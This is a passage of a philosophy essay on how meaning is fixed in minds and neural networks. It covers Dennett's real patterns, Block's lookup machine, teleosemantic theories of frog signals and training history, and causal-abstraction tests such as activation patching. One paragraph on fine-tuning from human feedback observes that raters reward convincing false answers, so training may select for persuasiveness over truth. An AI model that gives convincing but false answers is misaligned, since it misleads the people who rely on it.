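Eventually the builders, Al and Bo, explain the boxes. Each spent years filling a database with true statements and attaching a program to deduce more. Button *a* makes box A pick a statement it counts as true and send it down the wire in English, using a standard computer code for the letters. Box B translates the sentence into its own internal language and checks it against its database. Red means true, green means false, and amber means the string is not a well-formed English sentence. With this explanation,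 anyone can write a string that produces red ("Whales don't fly") or green ("New York is the capital of Spain").

So it is possible to explain every case and still miss a regularity that runs through all of them. Dennett grants that there must be some description of the red strings in terms of their digits alone, but it would be hopelessly long, and nobody could use it to compose a new red string. He thinks the same difficulty arises outside meaning. It would be similarly hard to specify the physical properties shared by all the sounds that people hear as an English "r".

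Some philosophers in the fable complain that "red" is not exactly truth in English, because some true sentences are too long to send and some statements in the databases have turned out to be false. A red string is better defined as a fairly short English sentence that box B counts as true, which sounds a lot like a description of what box B's program does. A researcher who thinks that causal structure fixes computation could call this a higher-level causal description, and could say the scientists should have looked for a simpler causal model of the program instead of following individual digits. The fable is therefore a good argument against relying on the smallest causal steps, but it does not rule out the view that some kind of causal structure is enough.

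The story also isn't an argument against appealing to history. The scientists solve the puzzle because the people who built the boxes tell them the answer, not by asking what the boxes would be good for. And because one interpretation is far better than any other, the story doesn't support Dennett's claim that meanings can be indeterminate.

### When a pattern is real

An observer can miss the regularity in the fable, which raises the question of what makes it real and not just a convenient way of talking. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with six pictures, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A simple program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". The program also adds different amounts of random noise to some of the pictures. D is almost perfect, A and C have 25% noise, and F has so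 much that nobody could tell it from pure noise.

Someone could transmit any of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is substantially shorter than the series itself. Conversely, Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it. The description has to belong to a system that can describe any picture of 900 dots. Sending just the letter "F" does not count, because a system that named every such picture would need names 900 bits long.

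For picture D, the sender can describe bar code and then list the few dots that break it. This method would fail for A and C if 25% noise means that a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour. There would be about 225 exceptions, each needing almost 10 bits to give its position, so the list alone would take some 2,200 bits. But a more efficient code exists. If a fraction $p$ of the dots are exceptions, the number of bits needed to record which ones they are is roughly

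$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

This comes to about 730 bits when $p$ is 0.25, so the pattern passes Dennett's test even with a short description of bar code added. When $p$ is 0.5, it comes to the full 900 bits, and no pattern remains.

The same reasoning supports labeling the feature "Arabic script" rather than "Arabic script or whatever was in the other 19%". The longer label avoids exceptions only by listing them, so it doesn't shorten the description. This does not solve the disjunction problem, though, because noise is not the same as error. A white dot in a black bar is an exception to the description, but not an error. Something is an error only relative to a norm, as with the coin tester, so an account of patterns cannot replace the search for reasons.

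His other main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick of a clock, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it was, and otherwise it turns off or stays off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and anyone who applies them can predict every later state perfectly.

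Nothing moves at this level, but some groups of cells, such as the five-cell "glider", reappear a little further along the grid every few ticks, and others, called eaters, can destroy gliders. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can make quick predictions, though these may be wrong when stray debris gets in the way. Such parts could in principle make up a general-purpose computer. It would need about ten trillion cells and, with cells a millimetre wide, a screen about three kilometres across. If this computer were playing chess, an observer could predict its future by thinking of a good chess move instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

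The observer needs a scheme for matching groups of cells to chess moves. Dennett says little about how complex this scheme may be, which matters because if it is elaborate enough, the chess game might come from the scheme rather than the cells. Millhouse has since proposed a stricter test. According to the website Geometry Matters, he argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less likely the pattern is to be real.

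### Two interpreters who are both right

Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a noisy picture. Jones treats the picture as a plain bar code with a lot of noise. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones calls noise, so his rule is more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Brown might say his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that his own is much easier to use and that he is getting just as rich by making more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much money errors lose and how much effort the calculations take.

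This case is fairly straightforward, since Brown's pattern contains more detail. Dennett then has the two men interpret a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ on some, so they sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will decide to kill herself. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, but over the long run they do equally well, and their successes show no regularity that either could use to improve. Each dismisses his failures as noise. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes.

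Donald Davidson, another philosopher influenced by Quine, thought the differences between rival interpretations were as harmless as the difference between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett's example is meant to show that rival interpretations can conflict much more seriously. He still does not think every interpretation is acceptable, and one that requires someone to have mistaken bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates is hard to defend.

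The obvious objection is that a close look at Ella's brain just before she acted would favour one of the interpretations. Dennett accepts this, but says that anyone who looked would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Both men had agreed to ignore such details to make practical predictions. That explains why neither has to abandon his method, but it is less clear why the details should not count as evidence about what Ella believed. Jerry Fodor would say they are exactly the right evidence, because he thinks beliefs are structures in the brain.

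Dennett recognises that his argument depends on Fodor being wrong about this. To show that an orderly pattern need not have an orderly original behind it, he made a second set of pictures. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, so that they gradually thinned out in between. A program then repeatedly chose a small vertical strip at random and gave all its dots the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although nothing in the process specified ten black dots followed by ten white ones. Similarly, people's behaviour might fit talk of beliefs even if the brain contains no sentences that match those beliefs one by one. The pictures show that this is possible, but Dennett has not produced a real Ella, with two interpretations that remain equally good however much evidence comes in.

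### Whether beliefs are useful fictions

If the choice of pattern is up to the observer, beliefs may look like useful fictions. Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity encouraged this charge of instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only a tool for prediction. Peter Smith objected that treating the Earth and the Moon as two points that attract each other is a useful simplification but strictly false, whereas Dennett wants to say that the patterns in people's behaviour are really there. Fred Dretske instead objected that centres of gravity are perfectly real.

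Dennett replies that a centre of gravity is an abstract object, and that some abstract objects are better than others. He defines his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. He thinks centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help to describe real forces, and beliefs because talk of them describes a real pattern in what people do. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns, but he notes that people have got rich "only by selling the patterns to others", not by betting on them.

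He also argues that patterns of this kind have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's colour and typeface matter less than whether people understand it, so anyone predicting the size of the crowd should consider what the sign means to passers-by.

This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs are *mere* fictions, because whether a description is shorter than the data does not depend on anyone's opinion. Dennett declines to say whether this view is a kind of realism or a kind of instrumentalism. His argument concerns a pattern in the behaviour of a whole person, while a claim about the Arabic script feature concerns one part of a system. However, he says elsewhere that he interprets the parts of a brain by the same principles as whole people. A part would then have a certain content if attributing that content helped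 to explain what the part contributes, but the example of Ella does not show how to test this for any particular part.

### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine whose behaviour fits the intentional stance perfectly but which, he argues, has no intelligence. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so Block imagines a large team of programmers writing down all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

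The machine would give a sensible reply to anything, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He rules out only some ways of producing it, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

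Block aims the example at the behaviourist view that intelligence just is a capacity for sensible replies, but it is also a problem for Dennett. The machine contains a real pattern by the test in *Real Patterns*, because "It says what Aunt Bertha would say" is far shorter than a list of all the stored conversations and predicts the output very well. So the test cannot distinguish a system that works out its replies from one that looks them up.

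One response is that nobody could build such a machine. Block estimates that it would need $10^{1500}$ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates from the age of the universe how long a conversation a memorizing machine could physically sustain. Block answers that he is discussing the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Anyone who rules it out because it needs too much storage or searching has already accepted his conclusion that the inner process matters.

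*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the example for another reason, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. If so, the example would not show that anyone has to examine those processes.

Dennett is unimpressed by merely logical possibilities. If physicists found something that attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet, he says, they would have more important things to worry about than what to call it. He also thinks Block draws the wrong lesson from stored answers. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night composing witty remarks and memorising them for later use, they would still be his, and still witty. A navigator who looks up an answer in a table is relying on mathematics that somebody did earlier. In Dennett's view, sensible replies from a giant table would show that an intelligent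 agent had been at work, although we might be unsure who it was.

Block would agree, since he gives the credit to the programmers. But the replies alone do not reveal that Wilde composed his own remarks and the machine did not. Dennett would have to look at how the machine works or how its table was filled to find out whose intelligence the replies display.

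## The view that selection and training history fix content

How somebody filled the table in Block's machine is a fact about its history. Some philosophers think such historical facts settle what inner states mean, a view known as teleosemantics. It holds that a state represents something if selection favoured the state for indicating that thing or for guiding behaviour according to it. The selection can occur through evolution, learning and perhaps the training of a network.

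The main attraction of this view is that it explains error without needing an interpreter. Just as a damaged gland keeps its selected function, a state whose function is to indicate predators keeps that function when there is no predator, and is then false. The state can even be wrong most of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that prey animals may often react to predators that are not there, because a needless escape does much less harm than a missed predator. If rustling grass causes nine alarms in ten, the statistics support "rustling grass" as the meaning, but the selection history supports "predator", because only the tenth alarm explains why animals with the alarm outlived those without it. Similarly, the 19% of tokens that don't fit the label "Arabic script" could be real errors, provided that training shaped the feature because of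 the other 81%.

Dennett agrees that an animal's norms come from selection but denies that the history of selection settles what those norms are. The frog has become the standard test case for this question.

### What a frog's visual signal means

A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark, moving object. In the wild this is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a moving pellet. A state in the frog's nervous system links seeing the object to snapping at it, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents.

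Millikan holds that the frog's signal means frog food. She looks at the system that uses the signal, here the one that catches prey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her theory, the signal's content is what had to be true of the world on the past occasions when using the signal helped frogs survive. There had to be food where the tongue landed, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

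Neander looks at the system that produces the frog's signal, and argues that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. It favoured a response to a certain look because things that looked that way were often food. On this view the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still be wrong about other things. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander adds a rule to ensure that the signal represents the object in front of the frog rather than the image on its retina. Selection favoured responding to the image only as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

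Fodor thought that the selection history supports neither answer. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as good for frogs as snapping at the other. If we may describe the function either way, the content depends on which description we choose, and teleosemantics was supposed to avoid that.

The usual reply relies on a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so when evolution selected hearts, there was selection *of* things that thump. But there is selection *for* a property only if that property helped to cause the selection, and only the pumping did. Selection can therefore be for just one of two effects even if they always occur together.

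This deals with side effects like thumping, but it doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the prey's appearance and its value as food helped cause the selection. Each theory needs a further rule about which part of the causal chain counts. Paul Pietroski invented a case in which this choice matters a great deal. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. She accepts this, even though a kimu may never have met a snorf and would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to see a red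 flag. On Neander's theory, it represents red, which is the more natural answer. However, her theory covers only perception, and it is unclear how to extend it to thoughts about tomorrow, since future events don't cause present thoughts.

The two theories disagree similarly about the Arabic script feature. The feature responds to characters the model has just read, so a theory like Neander's favours "this is Arabic script". It is useful to later parts of the model because another Arabic character usually follows, so a theory like Millikan's favours "an Arabic character is coming". Someone could know the whole training history and still not know which theory to apply.

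### Millikan's reply to Dennett

Millikan holds that gaps in our evidence are not gaps in the history, but she thinks the history itself contains some indeterminacy. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. If selection similarly pulled a sense organ between two slightly different kinds of information, its signal would be equivocal. The frog's signal is vague in a different respect. Millikan rules out "shadow crossing the retina", because the shadow plays no part in how a flick of the tongue leads to another generation of frogs. But she doubts that any principle could settle whether the relevant cause is a fly, nutrition or certain protein molecules.

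She calls such indeterminacy local, unlike Quine's holistic kind, because it does not spread from one trait to others. Doubts about what the peacock's tail is for give us no reason to doubt what its heart is for. This is a good reply to the sweeping version of Dennett's conclusion, but a much weaker reply to the modest version, because Dennett could accept her account of the frog almost unchanged.

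Millikan's other argument concerns the intentional stance itself. After seeing a creature behave sensibly a few times, we predict that it will continue to. Dennett stresses that many different mechanisms could produce sensible behaviour. Millikan replies that many more could produce it for a while and then stop, so we need some reason to expect it to last. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has ink marks that resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the hidden part to resemble the rest of Stockholm only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, she argues, apparent rationality is a reliable guide to future behaviour only if natural selection, or something it produced, designed the creature to be rational. If so, the intentional stance depends on the design stance, whereas Dennett thinks the intentional stance is the more basic of the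 two.

This is persuasive as an argument about evidence, but less so as an argument that rationality *consists in* having such a history, which Millikan also believes. Someone who could examine the whole mechanism would have another reason to trust its future behaviour. Two files with identical weights will give identical outputs for the same inputs under the same conditions, regardless of how each file was produced.

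Her view also implies that a state can lose its definite content in unusual conditions. When a stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, she says, what the viewer "sees" is equivocal between the two, because eyes evolved in a world where this hardly ever happened. Applied to a network, her view would imply that a feature may mean nothing definite when an input unlike anything in the training data activates it.

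### Learning as a source of functions

Evolution cannot have selected a mental representation of skyscrapers, but Dretske proposed that learning can give a state a function of its own. Suppose a child is learning to recognise dogs, and a brain state comes to control what the child does because it indicates dogs. That state then has the function of indicating dogs, and if a fox later triggers it, the child has made a mistake.

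Dretske came to think that learning was necessary to fix content after considering some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upwards, which kills them. The bacteria's internal magnets are then misrepresenting if their function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and Dretske could find nothing to settle which function they have. He thought an animal that can always learn new ways of recognising the same thing is different, because no fixed list of cues covers everything that might set off its inner state. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is fixed after all.

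Fodor's objections to Dretske are better known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he argued that there is no principled line between learning and having learned. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and nothing marks the point after which their wrong uses count as mistakes. He also imagined a pupil who finishes learning about dogs and immediately takes a fox for one. Had the fox appeared just before the lessons ended, it would have caused the same state, so we could equally say that the pupil learned to represent "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs would explain the pupil's meaning by the teacher's, and Dretske wanted to explain meaning without presupposing any. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, similarly argues that Dretske's learning period presupposes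 the kind of organisation it is supposed to explain.

### When the weights stop changing

Many neural networks have a definite end to their learning period, because developers stop training at a recorded step and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Mistakes can be defined even without an end point, since each training example comes with a right answer and the model can be wrong from the first step. But these right answers apply only to the model's outputs. They don't specify when the Arabic script feature should be active, and training changes the feature only through its effects on the predictions. Fodor's fox example is therefore still a problem for internal states. If some strange text would already have activated the feature at the last step of training, nothing in the training excluded that text from what the feature means.

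It is also debatable whether training is a kind of selection. Natural selection works on a population of variants, while training repeatedly adjusts one network in a calculated direction. Justin Garson has proposed a looser definition of selection that requires only that a process retain some things rather than others. In one respect, training suits teleosemantics better than evolution does. Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on details as fine as individual mental representations, but a training algorithm adjusts every weight according to that weight's effect on the score.

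Not every feature necessarily has a selected function. Changing one weight can affect many features, and some of them may be side effects, like the thumping of the heart. To show that training selected a feature *for* what it now contributes, researchers would have to check copies of the model saved during training to see whether the feature already helped and whether training strengthened it for that reason.

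Frozen weights also preserve old functions. Many philosophers tie function to recent selection, so they hold that a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. When a network's weights are frozen, its last round of training remains its most recent selection for as long as people use it, even if the things its features indicate have since disappeared.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a narrower goal, which starts selection again with a new standard. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, because the people ranking its answers are usually told to favour truthful ones. A feature from earlier training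 could gain a new function if fine-tuning preserves it because it helps the model answer truthfully.

However, people reward answers they *believe* to be true. They reward a convincing false answer as much as a true one, so we could equally say that fine-tuning selects for convincing answers. The developers presumably wanted approval only as a sign of truth, but saying so appeals to the teacher's intentions again. That is acceptable for an artifact, as long as we accept that the resulting meaning is derived.

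Models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Given a few colour names and their numerical codes, a large model can work out the codes for other names. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as real learning, because other researchers have found that it works like a temporary version of the training algorithm. They think it can give internal states functions that last only as long as the prompt. But nothing rewards the model's answers during this process, so no state persists *because* it succeeded. Millikan's theory explains these functions better. Selection favoured the mechanism that matches an octopus's skin to its surroundings, and each skin pattern gets its function from that mechanism, even if no octopus has ever had that pattern before. Training may similarly have favoured a general ability to continue patterns in a text, and a state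 that forms during one prompt could get its function from that ability.

A new use gives a feature a new function without changing anything inside the network. If engineers connect an alarm to an existing feature, they have selected that feature for a new job, much as the franchise-holder in Panama selected the coin tester. On Millikan's account, selection for one job does not cancel selection for another, so the same activation could be correct for the feature's job in the model and a false alarm for its job in the alarm system.

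### Two properties that always occur together

Suppose that developers train a network to recognise cows, and that every cow in the training images is standing on grass, while no other image contains any grass. Training reduces the average penalty, or loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer when its weights are $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference between the answer and the label. The formula has no term for cows or grass, so the numbers stay the same whether we call the labelled images "cows" or "grassy scenes". The gradient, the list of slopes that determines how the algorithm changes each weight, also stays the same.

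In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez derives a similar result for evolution. An imaginary creature called Democritus grabs everything orange and round, and most of these things are peaches. If it grabs 36 peaches that each add one unit of fitness, and four other things that add nothing, it gains 36 units in total. If its detector is described as a peach detector, it has 36 hits worth one unit each and four worthless false alarms. If it is described as a detector of orange, round things, it has 40 hits worth 0.9 units on average. The total is the same because the two descriptions only classify the same events differently.

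But selection *for* a property depends on what caused the result, and equal totals don't show that the causes were the same. A very small network makes this clearer. It has one input, $c$, that is 1 when there is a cow shape and 0 otherwise, and another, $g$, that does the same for grass. Its output is $w_c c + w_g g$, which should be 1 for the labelled images and 0 for the rest, and the penalty is the square of the error. Since $c$ and $g$ are equal in every training image,

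$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_g}$$

Each step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If both start at 0, both end at 0.5, and the network relies equally on cows and grass. If they start at 0.8 and 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. Training strengthened both responses equally, so the second network responds mainly to cows because of its starting weights. If the network had no grass input, training could only have strengthened its response to cows.

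So "selected for" separates the two properties when the network can respond to only one of them, as Neander said of the frog. In larger networks, one property may also be easier to compute from the image, and training may strengthen the response to it more. In that case there is a fact about which property contributed more, though it could easily be the grass. When both responses contribute equally, the history inside the network gives no reason to prefer either property.

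Martínez's solution is to build a single content out of the candidates by finding a natural kind whose properties cluster together for a reason. This works for peaches, because being a peach explains the colour, shape and food value. It would not help with cows and grass, because they do not form a kind.

The relevant history could also include the people who wrote the labels. They were looking for cows, and would have given a cow on sand the same label. If that history counts, a network that answers "cow" to an empty field is wrong, which is surely what its developers would say. But if other people had labelled the same images while looking for grass, their labels would have divided the images in the same way, and the network would have gone through exactly the same weights at every step. Teleosemanticists who count the labellers must therefore say that the two networks' identical internal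 states differ in content, and that the difference, as with Dennett's coin tester, comes entirely from what people wanted.

### Shea's account and structural correspondence

In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, history has a smaller role. Content depends on the task a system performs and on the relations it exploits, between its inner states and the world, to perform that task. A task function is an outcome stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping the system in existence. The relation exploited can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states mirror relations among other things. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. Some models of how rats find short routes rely on this match between connections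 and distances.

Structural correspondences are easy to find. The relations among states in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between some asteroids. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren describe how such matches can mislead AI researchers. For example, some have argued that large models increasingly share a similar internal structure because they all approximate the same reality. But Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance similarities, and much of the apparent agreement disappeared once they corrected for this.

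Iwan Williams applies Shea's theory to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He asks whether the model's later processing is sensitive to the relation between its internal states, and whether the match between that relation and something outside the model explains its success. On the first question, he discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They took the vector (list of numbers) that a model added to its activations when it changed "Poland" into "Warsaw", and added it while the model processed other prompts. This could turn "China" into "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

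Even if models use a relation of this kind, it could correspond to the real relation between countries and capitals or just to the way people use the words. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer, but it would still be the most likely next word. On Shea's theory, whether a model that answers "Warsaw" has failed depends on its task. It has succeeded if developers trained it only to predict text, but failed if they also fine-tuned it to give true answers.

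The task alone doesn't settle what the internal states represent. A model trained only on prediction might represent the real capitals as a step towards its prediction. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could first represent the right answer and then predict a wrong one. Williams therefore proposes adjusting the activations to match either the real geography or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. Geography and word statistics can differ, because "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital.

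Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed a model's activations away from those that matched a city's true coordinates, and the model became much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test the rival explanation from word statistics. They also scored the answers against the truth. Because the models had been trained only to predict text, the right standard would have been the probability of each answer.

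Shea's theory is the most useful form of teleosemantics for interpretability, mainly because it leads to experiments that could favour one content over another. But history supplies only the standard of success, and causal tests have to show which relation the network exploits to meet it. If two outside structures matched perfectly, no adjustment could bring the activations closer to one without bringing them closer to the other, so the content would be indeterminate between them, as in the example of the cows and the grass.

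### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, talks just as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary or personal history, so teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard creates an exact replica of his Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so there is no basis for calling it broken, though we might want to. Others compare meaning to water, whose real nature people could not have discovered from its appearance. As Landau and Keren explain Shea's view, Swampman has no settled contents at first but can acquire them by interacting with the world and learning from feedback.

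The equivalent for AI would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. (An ordinary copy of a model is different because it inherits the original's history.) The accidental model would give the same answers as the trained one and respond the same way to every intervention. Someone who wanted only to predict or control it could ignore its lack of history. But according to teleosemantics, its internal states could not be mistaken, at least until it learned something or somebody put it to use.

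### Accepting more than one content

Most teleosemanticists try to resolve the indeterminacy in what the frog's signal means, but *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) suggests accepting it. Bergman divides the frog's success into eight steps, from a speck crossing its field of vision to the digestion of an insect. All eight help to explain why the mechanism spread, so the signal has several contents, including "there is a speck flitting by" and "there is an insect flitting by".

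Philosophers want content to set a standard for error, make sense of behaviour and specify what information a state carries. Bergman argues that several contents can do all this together. Each sets its own standard, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is right in one respect and wrong in another. The contents are also compatible, since the signal makes both a speck and an insect more likely. The main problem is that truth normally seems to be all or nothing, and Bergman admits that a defender of this view still has to explain how we can call representations simply true. The view also risks admitting absurd contents, such as "an insect before a certain date or a pellet after it", which fits every past success equally well. Bergman excludes these by relying on an unanalysed distinction between natural and artificial similarities, on the grounds that many other areas of philosophy need it too.

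This is close to what Dennett says about such cases, except that the history fixes the whole set of contents and no interpreter has to choose among them. It also suggests a sensible way to treat the Arabic script feature, whose content could include both "this is Arabic script" and "an Arabic character is coming." Researchers who report its error rate would then have to say which standard they use. If the feature were active on the last character of an Arabic quotation in an English article, it would be right by the first standard and wrong by the second.

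## The view that causal structure fixes what a network computes

If causal structure fixes what a network computes, a trained model and an accidental copy of its weights compute the same thing. This view fits common sense. If lightning assembled a working pocket calculator, the calculator would add. We could find this out by pressing the keys and looking inside, and its origin would not change what we found.

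In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this view for neural networks. They imagine that neuroscientists could record any activity in a brain and alter any part of it at will. Much would still be left to explain, because recordings don't show which parts belong together or what algorithm they carry out. Researchers who study neural networks are already in this position.

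Proponents of the causal view hold that explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it and saying what would have happened if that had been different. This account of explanation supports their best argument, which is that if an algorithm correctly predicts the effects of every internal change to a network, it is hard to see what the network's history or purpose could add to our knowledge of how it works.

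### Matching a network to an algorithm

A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each one that determines its value from the values of certain others. A neural network is already a causal model, called the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ here, because its activations are variables and its weights help define the rules. The algorithm that researchers suspect the network implements is a high-level model, $\mathcal{H}$, with far fewer variables. Intervening on either model means overriding a rule, usually by holding a variable at some value, and letting the rest run as usual.

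An alignment map connects the two models. One part of it, $\tau$, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other part, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this map if, for every intervention $i$ that the map covers,

$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\bigr)=\mathrm{Run}\bigl(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

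Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the final values of all of a model's variables. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. The two results must be the same.

In the simplest kind of alignment map, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and some neurons may belong to no group. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which the task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the answers. In a small network for this task, the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the objects in the first pair. One neuron computes $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and its neighbour computes $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. Neither activation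 alone is enough to determine whether the pair matches, but the two are equal only when $x_1=x_2$. The map therefore assigns both neurons to the variable "the first pair matches" and counts it as true when their activations are equal.

### Adding three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain how to test such a claim, with the example of a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$, stores the result at some location, and then adds $z$. The network's correct answers don't show this, because it could have added the digits in another order or all at once.

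The test is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the state of the location that supposedly carries $S$. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the state of that location with the saved one. If the location really carries $S$, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12. Other hypotheses about the location make their own predictions:

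| What the location carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| $x$ only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The finished total, $x + y + z$ | 15 |
| $x + z$ | 10 + 2 = 12 |

The last row shows why one trial is not enough. A location that carries $x + z$ would also produce 12. If the saved state comes from (4, 5, 7) instead, the $x + y$ hypothesis still predicts 12, but the $x + z$ hypothesis predicts 13. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs to try. The formal definition, as stated in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), requires a match for every input and every intervention on the network.

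Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of trials that come out as the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(b,s)\in T}\mathbf{1}\bigl[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr]$$

$T$ is the set of trials. In each trial, $b$ is the input the network is processing and $s$ is the input that supplies the saved state. $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the swap at location $L$, and $A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output when $S$ takes its value from $s$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

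This score can make a bad hypothesis look better than it is. Two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7% of the time, and in those trials the algorithm predicts no change. A location with no effect on the output would therefore score 6.7%, and it would score much higher in a task with only two or three possible answers. Geiger and colleagues addressed this in their experiments by focusing on swaps that should change the answer.

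They also describe a network in which a probe would mislead. One of its three inner units holds $x + y$, another holds $z$, and a third holds the total. Only the unit with the total is connected to the output. A probe can read $x + y$ perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's state does not change the output, so the unit has no role function in the addition. Researchers also learn more from interchange interventions than from switching a component off. Setting the Arabic script feature to zero showed that it mattered to the model's predictions, but inserting a state from another input tests which value the state carries. Because the network produced that state itself, researchers are also less likely to be studying its response to something that never normally occurs.

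### What the method has found in trained networks

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They had trained it further to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were artificial and rather hard to follow. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT classified about 88% of the pairs correctly, compared with 46% for an older type of network.

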